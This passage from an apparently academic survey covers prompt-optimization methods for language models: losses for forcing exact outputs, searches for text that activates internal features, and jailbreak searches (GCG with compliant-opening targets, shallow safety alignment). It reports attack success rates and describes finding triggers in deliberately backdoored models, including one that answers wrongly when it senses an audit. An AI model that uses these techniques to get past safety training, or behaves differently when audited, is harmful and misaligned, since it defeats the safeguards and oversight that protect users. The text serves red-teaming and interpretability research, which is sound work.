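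The cause was a small numerical difference between teacher forcing and greedy decoding. Teacher forcing processes the whole passage at once, while greedy decoding builds it up token by token. The software that runs the model adds numbers in a different order depending on the length of the text, which slightly changes the logits. The search had stopped as soon as each target token's logit was barely above its closest rival's, so this change could put the rival ahead during greedy decoding. Making greedy decoding use the same full-length computation restored most of the lost tokens, but higher numerical precision alone did not.

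The alternative was to count a token as solved only if its logit exceeded all others by a set margin. With a margin of 2, greedy accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B rose to 97.1%. It reached 100% when the loss also gave more weight to tokens that fell short of the margin, but the average passage length fell from 1,251 tokens to 588. Searching for a text prompt carries the same numerical risk, and the simplest check is to generate the output and compare it with the target.

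### Scores that give more weight to the failed token

The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the target's logit is already largest at the failed token. After prompt A, its size is 0.99 at the first position and 0.01 at each of the others. The problem arises when the search compares whole prompts, because nine likely tokens can outweigh one unlikely token. Several other scores reduce or remove this effect. The table applies them to the ten-token example, again with one rival per position.

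| Score | Prompt A | Prompt B | Better prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability (higher is better) | −4.70 | −5.11 | A |
| Margin loss, no required lead (lower is better) | 4.60 | 0 | B |
| Margin loss, required lead of 5 (lower is better) | 13.2 | 45.9 | A |
| Mellowmax of the token losses (lower is better) | 2.39 | 0.51 | B |
| Loss of the worst token (lower is better) | 4.61 | 0.51 | B |
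| Consecutive-match score (higher is better) | 0.001 | 0.964 | B |

#### Margins

For each target token, the margin loss in *PAL* is the highest logit among the other tokens minus the target's logit, or zero if that difference is negative. Summed over the string, it works like the loss that Skapars and colleagues use, but with logits instead of probabilities.

*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) requires the target token to lead by 5, which makes it about 148 times as likely as its closest rival. It first optimizes continuous vectors and then replaces them with real tokens, and the extra lead is meant to help the result survive the replacement. But a large required lead brings back the original problem. Prompt B's ten tokens each lead by only 0.4, so they all incur a penalty, and A gets the lower loss once the required lead exceeds about 1. Tarasov and colleagues avoid this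 by requiring every token to meet their margin separately, so a large lead at one position can't make up for a failure at another.

Cross-entropy and the margin loss are two ends of a range. Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ and multiplying the loss by $T$ gives

$$T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T} - z_t \;\longrightarrow\; \max_k z_k - z_t \quad \text{as } T \to 0$$

At $T = 1$ this is cross-entropy, and near zero it is the margin loss with no required lead. Tarasov and colleagues tested several values of $T$, counting a passage as solved when every target token was the top choice. With Pythia-1.4B, the average length of a solved passage was 421 tokens at $T = 1$, 670 at $T = 0.25$ and 582 at $T = 0.1$. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose less, from 1,424 tokens at $T = 1$ to 1,574 at $T = 0.25$.

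The log-probabilities, however, improved less at the lower $T$. With Pythia, the embedding improved the passage's total log-probability by 1,622 bits at $T = 1$ but only 1,346 bits at $T = 0.25$, even though the passages were longer at $T = 0.25$. Moving the loss toward the margin thus made more tokens the top choice but raised the probability of sampling them less, as the ten-token example suggests.

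#### The worst token

Another option is to score the string by its least likely token. If that token has a probability above one half, greedy decoding must produce the string. But a score that depends only on the worst token ignores progress everywhere else. Mellowmax is a smoother version. For token losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ it is

$$\frac{1}{\omega} \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\omega \ell_i}\right)$$

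Mellowmax approaches the average loss as $\omega$ approaches zero, and the highest loss as $\omega$ becomes very large. At $\omega = 1$, the value used in the table, it is the logarithm of the average of $1/p_i$, so a token with a probability of 0.01 contributes 100 and one with 0.99 contributes about 1. In the ten-token example, any $\omega$ above about 0.04 ranks B first. Mellowmax still doesn't test whether greedy decoding would produce the string, because a token with a probability of 0.3 may or may not be the most likely one.

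A related loss ignores any token whose probability has passed 60%, so the search can't gain by making solved tokens more certain.

#### Counting matched tokens

Attacks on agents, models that act by calling software tools, often need an exact string such as a tool's name. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, use a score from an earlier attack called UDora:

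$$\frac{m + \bar{p}}{L + 1}$$

Here $L$ is the number of target tokens, $m$ is the number of consecutive target tokens, starting from the first, that are the model's top choice, and $\bar{p}$ is the average probability of the target tokens up to and including the first mismatch. Since $\bar{p}$ is at most 1, an extra matched token nearly always outweighs any change in the probabilities. Tokens after the first mismatch don't affect the objective. This suits greedy decoding because the model would never reach those tokens with the correct target tokens before them.

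The score can still rise without progress on the token that fails. If three matched tokens have a probability of 0.5 and the next has 0.2, $\bar{p}$ is 0.43. If the three rise to 0.9 and the next falls to 0.05, $\bar{p}$ rises to 0.69. The count also changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Xu and colleagues therefore use the cross-entropy gradient to propose changes to the prompt and the match score to choose among them.

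Xu and colleagues tested their attack on Llama-3.1-8B with the modified sampling described above (temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9). It succeeded on 75% of a set of harmful agent tasks, 13 percentage points more than the best version of UDora. Both attacks use the match score, so the gain must come from other changes, and the comparison doesn't show whether the match score beats cross-entropy. Instead of always inserting the target string at the highest-scoring places in the model's output, they sample the places and then drop the least promising versions.

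#### Comparisons with cross-entropy

There is little evidence that any of these scores works better for text prompts. *PAL* reports that the margin loss beat cross-entropy in attacks on language models and attributes this to cross-entropy's vanishing gradients. That explanation is doubtful while the target token is still unlikely, because cross-entropy's gradient is then close to its maximum. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* obtained results with both losses.

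In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) ran a more controlled test on Gemma-3-12B, changing one part of a jailbreak search at a time. They ran three searches for each of 15 harmful requests, then measured how well the resulting text worked on 100 other requests. A margin loss with a required lead of 5 and five times the weight on the first token did slightly worse than cross-entropy. The loss that ignores tokens above 60% probability also did worse when the search used one request, but its median result was about 1.5 times that of cross-entropy when the search used ten at once.

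These results provide little evidence about exact strings, because the outcome was a judge's rating of harm on new requests. This margin loss was also not well matched to greedy decoding. In the ten-token example, even with the extra weight on the first token, it gives A a loss of 51.6 and B a loss of 64.3. There seems to be no controlled comparison of mellowmax with cross-entropy for exact strings.

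Despite its failures, cross-entropy is a useful guide on average. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search methods on four models, all using cross-entropy. The methods that reached lower losses also produced responses that overlapped more with the target string (rank correlation 0.96). But an average can hide individual prompts like A, so a search for greedy decoding can use cross-entropy for its gradient and a margin or match score to pick the final prompt.

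### Training a model to write the prompts

All these methods start a new search for each string. Li and colleagues instead trained an investigator, a language model that reads a target string and writes a prompt for it. The main part of its reward is the log-probability that the target model assigns to the string after the prompt. The full objective, averaged over the prompts that the investigator writes, is

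$$\log p(y \mid x) + \beta_2 \log p(x) - \beta_1 \log p_\theta(x \mid y)$$

Here $p$ is the target model and $p_\theta$ is the investigator. The second term is a prior over prompts. It discourages gibberish by rewarding prompts that are likely text under the target model. The third term rewards the investigator for spreading its probability over many prompts.

If both weights are 1, the best possible investigator writes each prompt with probability proportional to $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. By Bayes' rule, this is the probability that the prompt came first, given that the string followed. How natural a prompt is can then outweigh how reliably it produces the string. Suppose a natural prompt has a probability of 10^−30 as text and gives the string a probability of 0.01, while a gibberish prompt has 10^−60 and gives the string 0.9. The ideal investigator would almost never write the gibberish. In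 their experiments on web text, Li and colleagues set $\beta_2$ to 0.1 and $\beta_1$ to 0.6. With $\beta_2$ at 0.1, the natural prompt still scores higher on the first two terms, −11.5 against −13.9.

The target model continued a million passages of web text by greedy decoding, and the investigator learned to predict each passage from its continuation. The investigator then generated pairs of prompts for new strings and learned to favor the prompt in each pair that made the target model more likely to produce the string.

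#### Asking the model to repeat the string

Some investigators learned to write mostly prompts that told the model to repeat the string. These prompts are valid solutions under the score and show that the model can output the string, but they don't show when it would do so without being told to.

*Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) searches for prompts that maximize one token's margin over the highest-scoring other token. Without a restriction, the search often takes the same shortcut of repeating the target token in the prompt, so the method rejects any prompt that contains it.

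A prior discourages repetition only if its weight is high enough. The prior scores the whole prompt, so including the string makes the prompt less likely. If the string adds −40 to the prompt's log-probability, repetition lowers the prompt's score by 40 with a weight of 1 but by only 4 with a weight of 0.1. At the lower weight, a natural lead-in that doesn't contain the string has to give the string a probability of about 2% to score as well, if the two prompts are otherwise equally likely.

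Li and colleagues dealt with this by training in rounds, each of which penalizes prompts that the investigators from earlier rounds would be likely to write. If the first round settles on repetition, the penalty pushes later rounds toward other kinds of prompt, such as a list of facts or topics that leads into the string, or the beginning of a text that the string naturally continues (for example, "The quick brown fox jumps" for the string "over the lazy dog").

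They tested this on 4,096 strings that the target model had produced from known passages. The first round raised the average score from −1.229 to −0.922 but cut the measure of variety from 0.897 to 0.400. Combining four rounds gave a lower average score than the first round, −1.150, but raised variety to 1.432. The best of several prompts also scored higher with four rounds, at −0.528 compared with −0.621 for the first round alone. Someone who needs only one working prompt can therefore benefit from variety even if the average prompt gets worse.

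Another test used 574 harmful strings and counted a prompt as successful if greedy decoding produced the exact string. The investigator had been trained on log-probability, which doesn't match greedy decoding, yet the best of 25 prompts succeeded for 98.8% of the strings on Llama-3.1-8B. One likely reason is that prompts asking for repetition can push the whole string's probability above one half, which guarantees that greedy decoding will produce it despite the mismatch. The same prompts succeeded less often on models they hadn't been optimized for, working for 75.8% of the strings on a larger Llama model and about 12% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

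## Finding readable text that activates an internal feature

A search over prompts can also try to increase a number inside a language model instead of one computed from its output. As in feature visualization for images, the aim is to see what some part of the network responds to. That part may be a neuron, a single number in one of the model's layers, or a direction in activation space, a weighted combination of many such numbers. The activation is the value of that number or combination for a given text. An output logit can also be the target, usually measured as a margin over other logits because the level of a raw logit is arbitrary.

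Many recent searches target the directions that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has learned. An SAE is a second network trained to rebuild the model's internal state by combining a few directions at a time from a long list. Each direction, called a latent, tends to respond to a narrower range of text than a neuron does.

Optimizing continuous vectors and then replacing each with the nearest real token often loses the activation gained in the search, so *Fluent dreaming for language models* swaps tokens directly, as GCG does. Without a constraint, this produces gibberish, so the method also needs something that favors readable text, as the image prior favors natural images.

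### Activation minus a penalty for unlikely text

The paper's method is called Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). For a text $t$ of $n$ tokens, its score is

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\, H(t), \qquad H(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $f(t)$ is the activation, and $H(t)$ is the text's cross-entropy per token, which is lower for more predictable text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the cross-entropy. The experiments used Pythia-12B, and 12-token pieces of ordinary text have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 under this model, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The paper therefore treats prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, a perplexity of about 400, as plausible ordinary text.

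The weight $\lambda$ sets how much activation the search will give up for more fluent text. At a weight of 1, a change that adds 1 to the cross-entropy has to add more than 1 to the activation to improve the objective. A good weight for one feature may be useless for another, because features differ in scale and in the kind of text that activates them. The right weight also depends on how much garbling the person reading the results will tolerate.

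EPO therefore keeps eight prompts, one for each of eight weights between 0.1 and 10. In each round, it makes 32 altered copies of every prompt, pools all 256, and picks the best one for each weight. A copy made from the prompt for one weight can be selected for another, which helps the search escape local optima. When the search ends, the researcher chooses among the resulting prompts.

These are three of the prompts that EPO found for the output token "dog", with the score of each worked out at three weights.

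| Prompt | Margin of "dog" | Cross-entropy | Score at λ = 10 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" | 0.97 | 4.5 | **−44.1** | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 5.3 | −50.1 | **−2.1** | 2.7 |
| "canine not running", a scrap of code, "shown standing1. > The" | 4.57 | 8.8 | −83.6 | −4.2 | **3.7** |

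All three make "dog" the most likely next token, and each is the best of the reported prompts at one of the weights.

Results vary a lot between runs. In 60 runs on a single neuron, the highest activation per run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so one low result is weak evidence that nothing activates the neuron more strongly.

### What each end of the range can hide

In the most fluent prompts, many words appear because the language model gives them high probability, not because the feature responds to them. For one neuron in layer 7, a fluent prompt about the reason "why Dadaab was created" produced an activation of only 0.22. Dadaab is a town in Kenya known for its refugee camps, so a reader might guess from this prompt that the neuron has to do with refugees or African history. But the same search reached 3.41 with a garbled prompt that doesn't mention Dadaab, about the reason "why Horus actually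 was awaited". The two prompts share the phrase about a reason.

The fluency term can also favor odd tokens. *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization* (Shabalin, Tan and colleagues, 2024) applied EPO to a small Gemma model and found that word fragments such as "increa" and "secon" kept appearing at the start of prompts. The model assigned these fragments a high probability as a first token, whatever the feature. Starting every prompt with the model's usual chat opening solved the problem.

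At the high-activation end, the search tends to combine several triggers in one prompt. One neuron in layer 10 responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", and EPO found that "example f.ie." activates it strongly. The neuron probably responds to several ordinary phrases whose effects add up, but someone who saw only that prompt might think it detects a strange abbreviation. Shabalin and colleagues saw a similar effect with a latent for the word "quite", whose strongest prompts mostly repeated the word. For another latent, which responds to repeated tokens, they found a strong prompt that included the fragment "shenan" without repeating it. They suspect that the search exploited a direct link between that token and the latent's direction.

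The safest guide to what activates a feature is whatever the prompts have in common across the whole range from fluent to garbled. For a neuron in layer 17, the fluent prompts read like advertisements for "the newest hit on TV", and the garbled ones list the names of television networks. Both are about television, but only the fluent prompts have the advertising style.

### ContextBench

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) built *ContextBench*, a set of 715 tasks for comparing such searches. In 205 of them, the target is an SAE latent of a Gemma or Llama model. They tested EPO and two variants of it. EPO-Assist has GPT-4o periodically rewrite the current prompts. EPO-Inpainting freezes the tokens with the highest activation and has another model fill in the rest. For comparison, they ran GCG without a fluency term and asked GPT-4o to write activating text, given the latent's description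 and top dataset examples.

A latent has a separate activation at every token, so the score has to combine them. Graham and colleagues tried both the highest activation at any token and the average over the text. The table shows the share of the benchmark's 102 Gemma latents for which each method beat the dataset examples that activate the latent most, counting only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9.

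| Method | Score: highest token | Score: average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 96% | 67% |
| EPO-Assist | 95% | 58% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 97% | 50% |
| GCG | 69% | 75% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 17% | 26% |

GCG ranks below the EPO methods when one strongly activating token is enough for a high score, but ranks first when the score is averaged over the whole text, perhaps because repeating a trigger is an easy way to raise an average.

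The fluency limits are loose. The lower limit excludes mere repetition, but the upper one allows a perplexity of about 8,100. The third "dog" prompt above, which contains a scrap of code, would pass if Pythia's figure is a fair guide. Graham and colleagues compared cross-entropy with five people's ratings of 80 texts and found a rank correlation of 0.94. The texts ranged from GPT-4o's sentences to EPO's, so the result confirms that cross-entropy separates clean text from garbled text, but it is weaker evidence that cross-entropy tracks small differences in fluency.

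The paper also reports activations divided by the latent's highest activation in the dataset. EPO-Inpainting averages 3.79 on this measure, EPO 3.11 and GPT-4o 0.45. These averages are less reliable than the win rates. A dataset example should score at most 1, but one scores 35, so the division must be wrong for at least some latents.

Other tasks in the benchmark use output logits as the score, and the search often takes shortcuts on them. In one task, EPO had to edit a story so that a given word became the likely continuation, and it inserted the word itself in 8 of 20 sampled stories. In another, the researchers had trained models to answer questions wrongly whenever a password appeared in the prompt, and EPO had to find the password. It recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never recovered a longer one, since finding part of a password does not improve the score.

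EPO did much better with an internal target than with one based on the model's output. One model answered wrongly if the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it, and EPO never found that trigger by raising the logits of wrong answers. Graham and colleagues then used examples of the trigger to find a direction in activation space that separates prompts with it from prompts without it. When EPO maximized activation along that direction, it found text much closer to the trigger, which caused wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. This approach requires examples of the trigger, but the result suggests that EPO had failed earlier more because of the score it was maximizing than because of its search method.

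### ADAPT

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, question whether fluency matters at all for this purpose. Their method starts with a beam search, which builds prompts token by token and keeps the best. It then mixes GCG's swaps with swaps for tokens that the model finds likely. The penalty applies only to the part of the cross-entropy above a chosen threshold $\tau$:

$$f(t) - \lambda_s \max(0,\, H(t) - \tau)$$

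The weight $\lambda_s$ starts low and rises with the search step $s$, so the search can first find text that activates the feature and then make that text more readable.

ADAPT was tested on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, with the activation at the last token measured against the top 15 dataset examples. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of latents, than EPO on 78.6%, and than BEAST, which uses only beam search, on 84.0%.

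GCG beat EPO on 63% of latents in Cardoso and colleagues' test, while EPO beat GCG on 92% in Graham and colleagues' ContextBench. Two differences could explain this. Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency when comparing activations, while Graham and colleagues discarded garbled results. Cardoso and colleagues also let GCG develop six separate prompts and keep the best, while Graham and colleagues ran it with one prompt at a time.

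Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG on 50 mostly difficult latents to test whether it would help the search by steering it away from dead ends. Larger penalty weights only lowered the activation. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) reports a similar result in a search for prompts that have the same effect as a given prompt, where a fluency penalty made the resulting prompts more readable but a worse match.

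Adding the penalty to GCG with a weight of 1 did not make its prompts significantly easier to interpret. Three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts for 60 latents from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than GCG's. For GCG without a penalty, prompts with higher activation also had higher ratings (correlation 0.645), and those that activated the latent more strongly than any dataset example were overwhelmingly interpretable.

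This is good evidence that a garbled prompt can still contain the right pattern. But the raters had already seen each latent's explanation and top examples, so they only had to recognize the pattern. Someone studying an unknown feature has to discover the pattern, and may need fluent text more than the raters did.

Cardoso and colleagues also searched for text that activates two latents at once, using a score from Shabalin and colleagues. The score for activations $a$ and $b$ is $(a^{0.1} + b^{0.1})^{10}$. Activations of 5 and 5 score 5,120, but 10 and 0 score only 10, so a prompt has to activate both latents to score well. When one latent was about Marvel films and the other about magnets, the search found a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark.

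### Optimized text and dataset examples

The usual way to interpret a feature is to run the model on a large body of text and read the passages that activate it most. These passages are real text, but which ones turn up depends on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron whose top sentences in one dataset suggested song titles, while its top sentences from Wikipedia had nothing to do with song titles. Some features also activate so rarely that the dataset may contain no examples of them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), 15% of the latents in a large SAE never activated in 10 million tokens of text split into short passages.

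A search can find triggers that are rare or missing in a dataset, such as the misspelling "exmaple" for the neuron that responds to examples. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is ordinary for a short text, EPO's prompts activated that neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than the best passages from 500 million tokens. Graham and colleagues describe a latent whose top examples mostly mention recent celebrities, but the search got higher activations with famous people from the past. The published description of another latent misled GPT-4o. The search showed that this latent mostly responds to the number "1".

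*Fluent dreaming for language models* also searched for text aligned with random directions in the model's activation space. EPO beat a scan of 100 million tokens when any text was allowed, but the scan did slightly better when cross-entropy had to stay below 6.

An EPO run took about 200 seconds on one GPU for one feature, whereas a single pass over a dataset covers thousands of features. Searching therefore makes most sense for a few features of special interest or for a newly found direction. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026), for example, looks for prompts that activate directions linked to a persona.

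### Whether to aim for the maximum

Both methods focus on a feature's highest activations, but ordinary text may activate the feature mostly at moderate levels, where it can behave differently. The neuron that responds to examples does so consistently only above an activation of 5. Below that, many unrelated prompts activate it, so "responds to examples" describes its moderate activations poorly. The problem also affects SAE latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) tested how accurately written explanations predict a latent's activations and found much lower scores on randomly chosen text than on a mixture of random and top-activating examples.

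Aiming for a typical activation $a$, either by maximizing $-|f(t) - a|$ instead of $f(t)$ or by stopping the search at that level, doesn't necessarily produce a typical input. The best evidence comes from images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, found that optimized images activated their targets about ten times as strongly as the top photographs did. When they stopped the search at the photographs' activation level, the resulting images had little contrast and hardly showed any meaningful feature. A search that stops early has probably added just enough of a pattern to the starting noise to reach the chosen activation.

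Matching the statistics of real images, as *VITAL* (2025) does for activations in earlier layers, constrains the content far more than one number can.

In their main experiment, Borowski and colleagues showed participants either images optimized to activate part of a network or the photographs that activated it most, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. Participants were right 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Photographs had an advantage because the new images were also photographs, but interpretations are usually meant to predict responses to real inputs.

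Nobody seems to have tested a typical-level score on text. A fluency penalty would keep the search away from the half-finished noise that spoiled the images, but text that has little to do with the feature can more easily reach a moderate activation by accident, so the search could return it. Reading dataset passages sampled at several levels of activation is a more direct way to learn what ordinary activations mean. Researchers can then use optimized text to test the resulting description. If a prompt activates the feature strongly but doesn't fit the description, the description is incomplete.

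## Using a compliant opening as the target in jailbreak search

A jailbreak search has no exact string to aim for, because a huge number of different answers would count as harmful. The ideal score would add up the probabilities of all of them. Zhu and colleagues write it as

$$\log \sum_{y \in H} p(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $H$ is the set of answers that a judge would mark as harmful. This is the logarithm of the expected utility $J(x)$ defined at the start, with the judge's verdict as $U$. But $H$ contains far too many answers to add up. A researcher could estimate the sum by sampling answers and judging them, but a search may compare hundreds of prompts at every step, and each prompt would need many long answers.

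Early automated searches avoided this problem by scoring only the beginning of the answer. They looked for inputs that raised the log-probability of a fixed compliant opening, called an affirmative target, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request.

### Why early searches scored the opening

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG with a compliant opening as the target. They expected that a model that started to comply would continue. They also considered using a full harmful answer, but that would tie the search to one answer when the model might be more likely to give others. It would also fit only one request, and they wanted a single piece of text that worked on many.

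People who wrote jailbreaks by hand had already tried asking the model to begin its answer with a compliant opening, but this rarely worked. On GPT-3.5, asking raised the success rate from 1.8% to 5.7%, while a single piece of text that GCG had optimized on other models reached 47%.

The target restates the request to keep the search on topic. In earlier work on models that accept images, it was often enough to target only the first token. With text, a search that aims only for "Sure" can succeed by changing the subject, such as by getting the model to agree to tell a joke.

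This score takes only one pass through the model, needs no judge, and has a usable gradient. A compliant answer can also be much easier to get than an exact string. On Vicuna-7B, an older search method called AutoPrompt produced the exact string for 25% of harmful strings but got compliance with 95% of harmful requests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt succeeded on 3% of strings and 45% of requests, but GCG succeeded about equally often on strings (57%) and requests (56%). The tasks aren't strictly comparable, because the search could write the whole prompt for a string but could only add text to the end of a request.

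Some of these results already suggested that improving the score might not make a jailbreak more likely to succeed. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a separate search for each request succeeded 56% of the time, but a single text optimized on 25 requests together worked on 84% of 100 new ones. A search for one request should do better, so either the separate searches got stuck or a low loss on one request does not reliably predict success. When Zou and colleagues tested their text on other models, its success rate rose during the first half of the search and then fell as the loss leveled off.

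Some early tests of success could not have revealed the problem. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of about thirty phrases, such as "I cannot" or "unethical", so an answer consisting only of the compliant opening would have passed.

### Why the opening often decides the rest

Targeting a compliant opening works best on models whose safety training mainly affects how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. They compared the next-token probabilities of safety-trained Llama-2 and Gemma models with those of their base models at each token of harmful answers. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

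An extreme case shows how this can make a model look safe. Split the probability of a harmful answer $h$ into its first token and the rest:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If training pushes the probability of the first token to zero, the whole answer has probability zero, even if the probability of the rest given that token is still 1. In that case, the model never gives this answer on its own, but it always completes the answer when something else supplies the first token.

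Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training would stop at the opening of a response. People who write example answers don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it almost never gets a penalty for continuing one.

Researchers can test how much a response's opening matters by supplying it directly instead of searching for a prompt that elicits it. When Qi and colleagues started base models' answers with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2–16% for Llama-2 and from 85% to 1–14% for Gemma, depending on the phrase. These models had no safety training, so the link between a refusal phrase and a harmless answer came from ordinary text.

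Llama-2-7B-Chat gave almost no harmful answers by default, but when its answer started with the first 5 tokens of a harmful one, it continued harmfully 42% of the time. With the first 40 tokens, it did so 57% of the time.

Qi and colleagues then trained the same model on a mix of ordinary requests and 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and turns into a refusal. Supplied openings now succeeded only 3% to 5% of the time. GCG's success rate on the same benchmark fell less, from 37% to 18%. If GCG worked only by producing a compliant opening, it shouldn't beat a method that supplies one. The comparison isn't exact, because the supplied tokens came from real harmful answers and GCG aimed for a standard phrase. Still, it suggests that the text GCG finds also affects what the model writes after the opening.

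Recent papers still treat shallow alignment as the normal condition. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes the first few tokens as decisive for whether the whole answer is safe. *ShallowDefend* (2026) makes the same point about current models, and trains one that first assesses the request and then states a decision. The difference between this model and an unaligned one is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. A standard compliant opening is a poor target for such a model, because its answers don't normally begin that way. But the fading suggests that the rest of the answer still depends heavily on one early choice.

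### Eight hundred attacks labeled by hand

Zhu and colleagues examined what models write after the opening. They ran GCG with the standard target on 50 harmful requests and four models: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They labeled all 800 answers by hand and counted an answer as a success only if it was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. The failures were of three types:

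- **Direct refusal:** the model declines from the start.
- **Incomplete:** the model gives the compliant opening, then stops or takes it back.
- **Unfaithful:** the model writes a full answer that doesn't do what the request asked, for example by being sarcastic or by treating the request as a question about a video game.

Roughly 90% of the attacks failed on each model. The failures were mostly refusals on Llama-2 and nearly always incomplete or unfaithful answers on Gemma-2.

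Attacks that reached a lower loss met fewer direct refusals, as expected when the target is a compliant opening. But incomplete and unfaithful answers became more common, and the overall failure rate changed much less than the mix of failures, staying above 80%.

In these failures, the model often produced the opening but still didn't give a complete, faithful answer. They differ from the failures that Liao and Sun found, in which a high loss on the first token kept the model from producing the opening at all.

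A search might fail to bring the loss low enough, so Zhu and colleagues also began the model's answer with the standard opening themselves, which is equivalent to a loss of zero. Direct refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than with GCG because many answers were still incomplete or unfaithful, a problem that no improvement in the search method could fix.

The role of this test is easier to see if the probability of a harmful answer is split according to whether the answer begins with the target opening $o$:

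$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = p(o \mid x)\,P(\text{harm} \mid x, o) + \bigl(1 - p(o \mid x)\bigr)\,P(\text{harm} \mid x, \text{not } o)$$

The search raises only $p(o \mid x)$, the probability of the opening given the prompt. Suppose prompt A gives the opening a probability of 0.9, but only 10% of the answers that start with it are harmful. Prompt B gives the opening a probability of 0.5, and 60% of those answers are harmful. Ignoring answers that begin differently, A produces a harmful answer 9% of the time and B 30%, but the search scores A higher.

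Supplying the opening $o$ sets $p(o \mid x)$ to 1, so researchers can measure how often harm follows it. This rate only estimates what an attack would achieve, because $P(\text{harm} \mid x, o)$ also depends on the prompt $x$. Zhu and colleagues found that success with a supplied opening and a simple prompt correlated with success in the full attack, so the estimate is at least useful for comparing openings.

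Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) call the affirmative target inconsistent, in the sense of Tramèr and colleagues, in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. In their example, GCG found a prompt after which Gemma 1.1 7B gave the target opening with a probability above 60%, but the rest of the answer was harmless. They score whole sampled answers instead. The same problem occurs when the search is over a model's weights. When Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) used this target to choose weight changes in *PRISONBREAK*, some altered models contradicted the opening or just repeated it.

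### Two faults with different remedies

Zhu and colleagues attribute these failures to two faults in the standard target. It is misspecified, because harmless answers can begin with the same words as harmful ones. It is also overconstrained, because it requires particular words when the model may naturally begin a compliant answer with others.

A more powerful search should help with overconstraint, which makes the score hard to optimize, but not with misspecification, which makes the score wrong. Zhu and colleagues gave GCG a larger search space by having it add 40 tokens to the request instead of 20. The success rate rose from 13% to 26% on Llama-2, where most failures were refusals, but only from 13% to 16% on Llama-3. It stayed at about 17% on Llama-3.1 and fell from 11% to 10% on Gemma-2.

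They also tested overconstraint directly by removing "Sure" from the target, because Llama-3 rarely starts an answer with "Sure" but often starts with "Here". The final losses were consistently lower, so the original wording had made the search harder. However, success rates stayed the same or improved only slightly, as one would expect if the shortened opening still allows harmless answers.

Other objectives keep the compliant opening as the target and add a term that lowers the probability of a refusal. The added term can't help much with a model like Gemma-2, which refused only 4% of the time when GCG added 20 tokens.

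### Choosing openings for each model

Zhu and colleagues still targeted an opening, because scoring one needs only a single pass, but they chose it separately for each model and request. They looked for openings that, when supplied, often led the model to give a full harmful answer, which addresses misspecification. They also wanted openings that the model was relatively likely to use before the search began, which addresses overconstraint.

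A longer opening tends to lead to a harmful answer more often, but each extra token makes the model less likely to produce the whole opening. Choosing a target therefore means weighing these two effects, and the best weighting depends on how powerful the search is.

The table compares the standard opening with one opening chosen for each request, when GCG could add 20 tokens. An automatic judge labeled the answers. The last column, calculated from the others, is the success rate among answers that weren't direct refusals.

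| Model | Opening | Success | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful | Success if not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Standard | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0% | 14.6% | 47% |
| Llama-2 | Chosen | 24.0% | 70.0% | 0% | 6.0% | 80% |
| Llama-3 | Standard | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% | 24% |
| Llama-3 | Chosen | 54.6% | 23.7% | 4.1% | 17.5% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1 | Standard | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% | 32% |
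| Llama-3.1 | Chosen | 45.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% | 33.0% | 55% |
| Gemma-2 | Standard | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% | 12% |
| Gemma-2 | Chosen | 42.0% | 17.0% | 6.0% | 35.0% | 51% |

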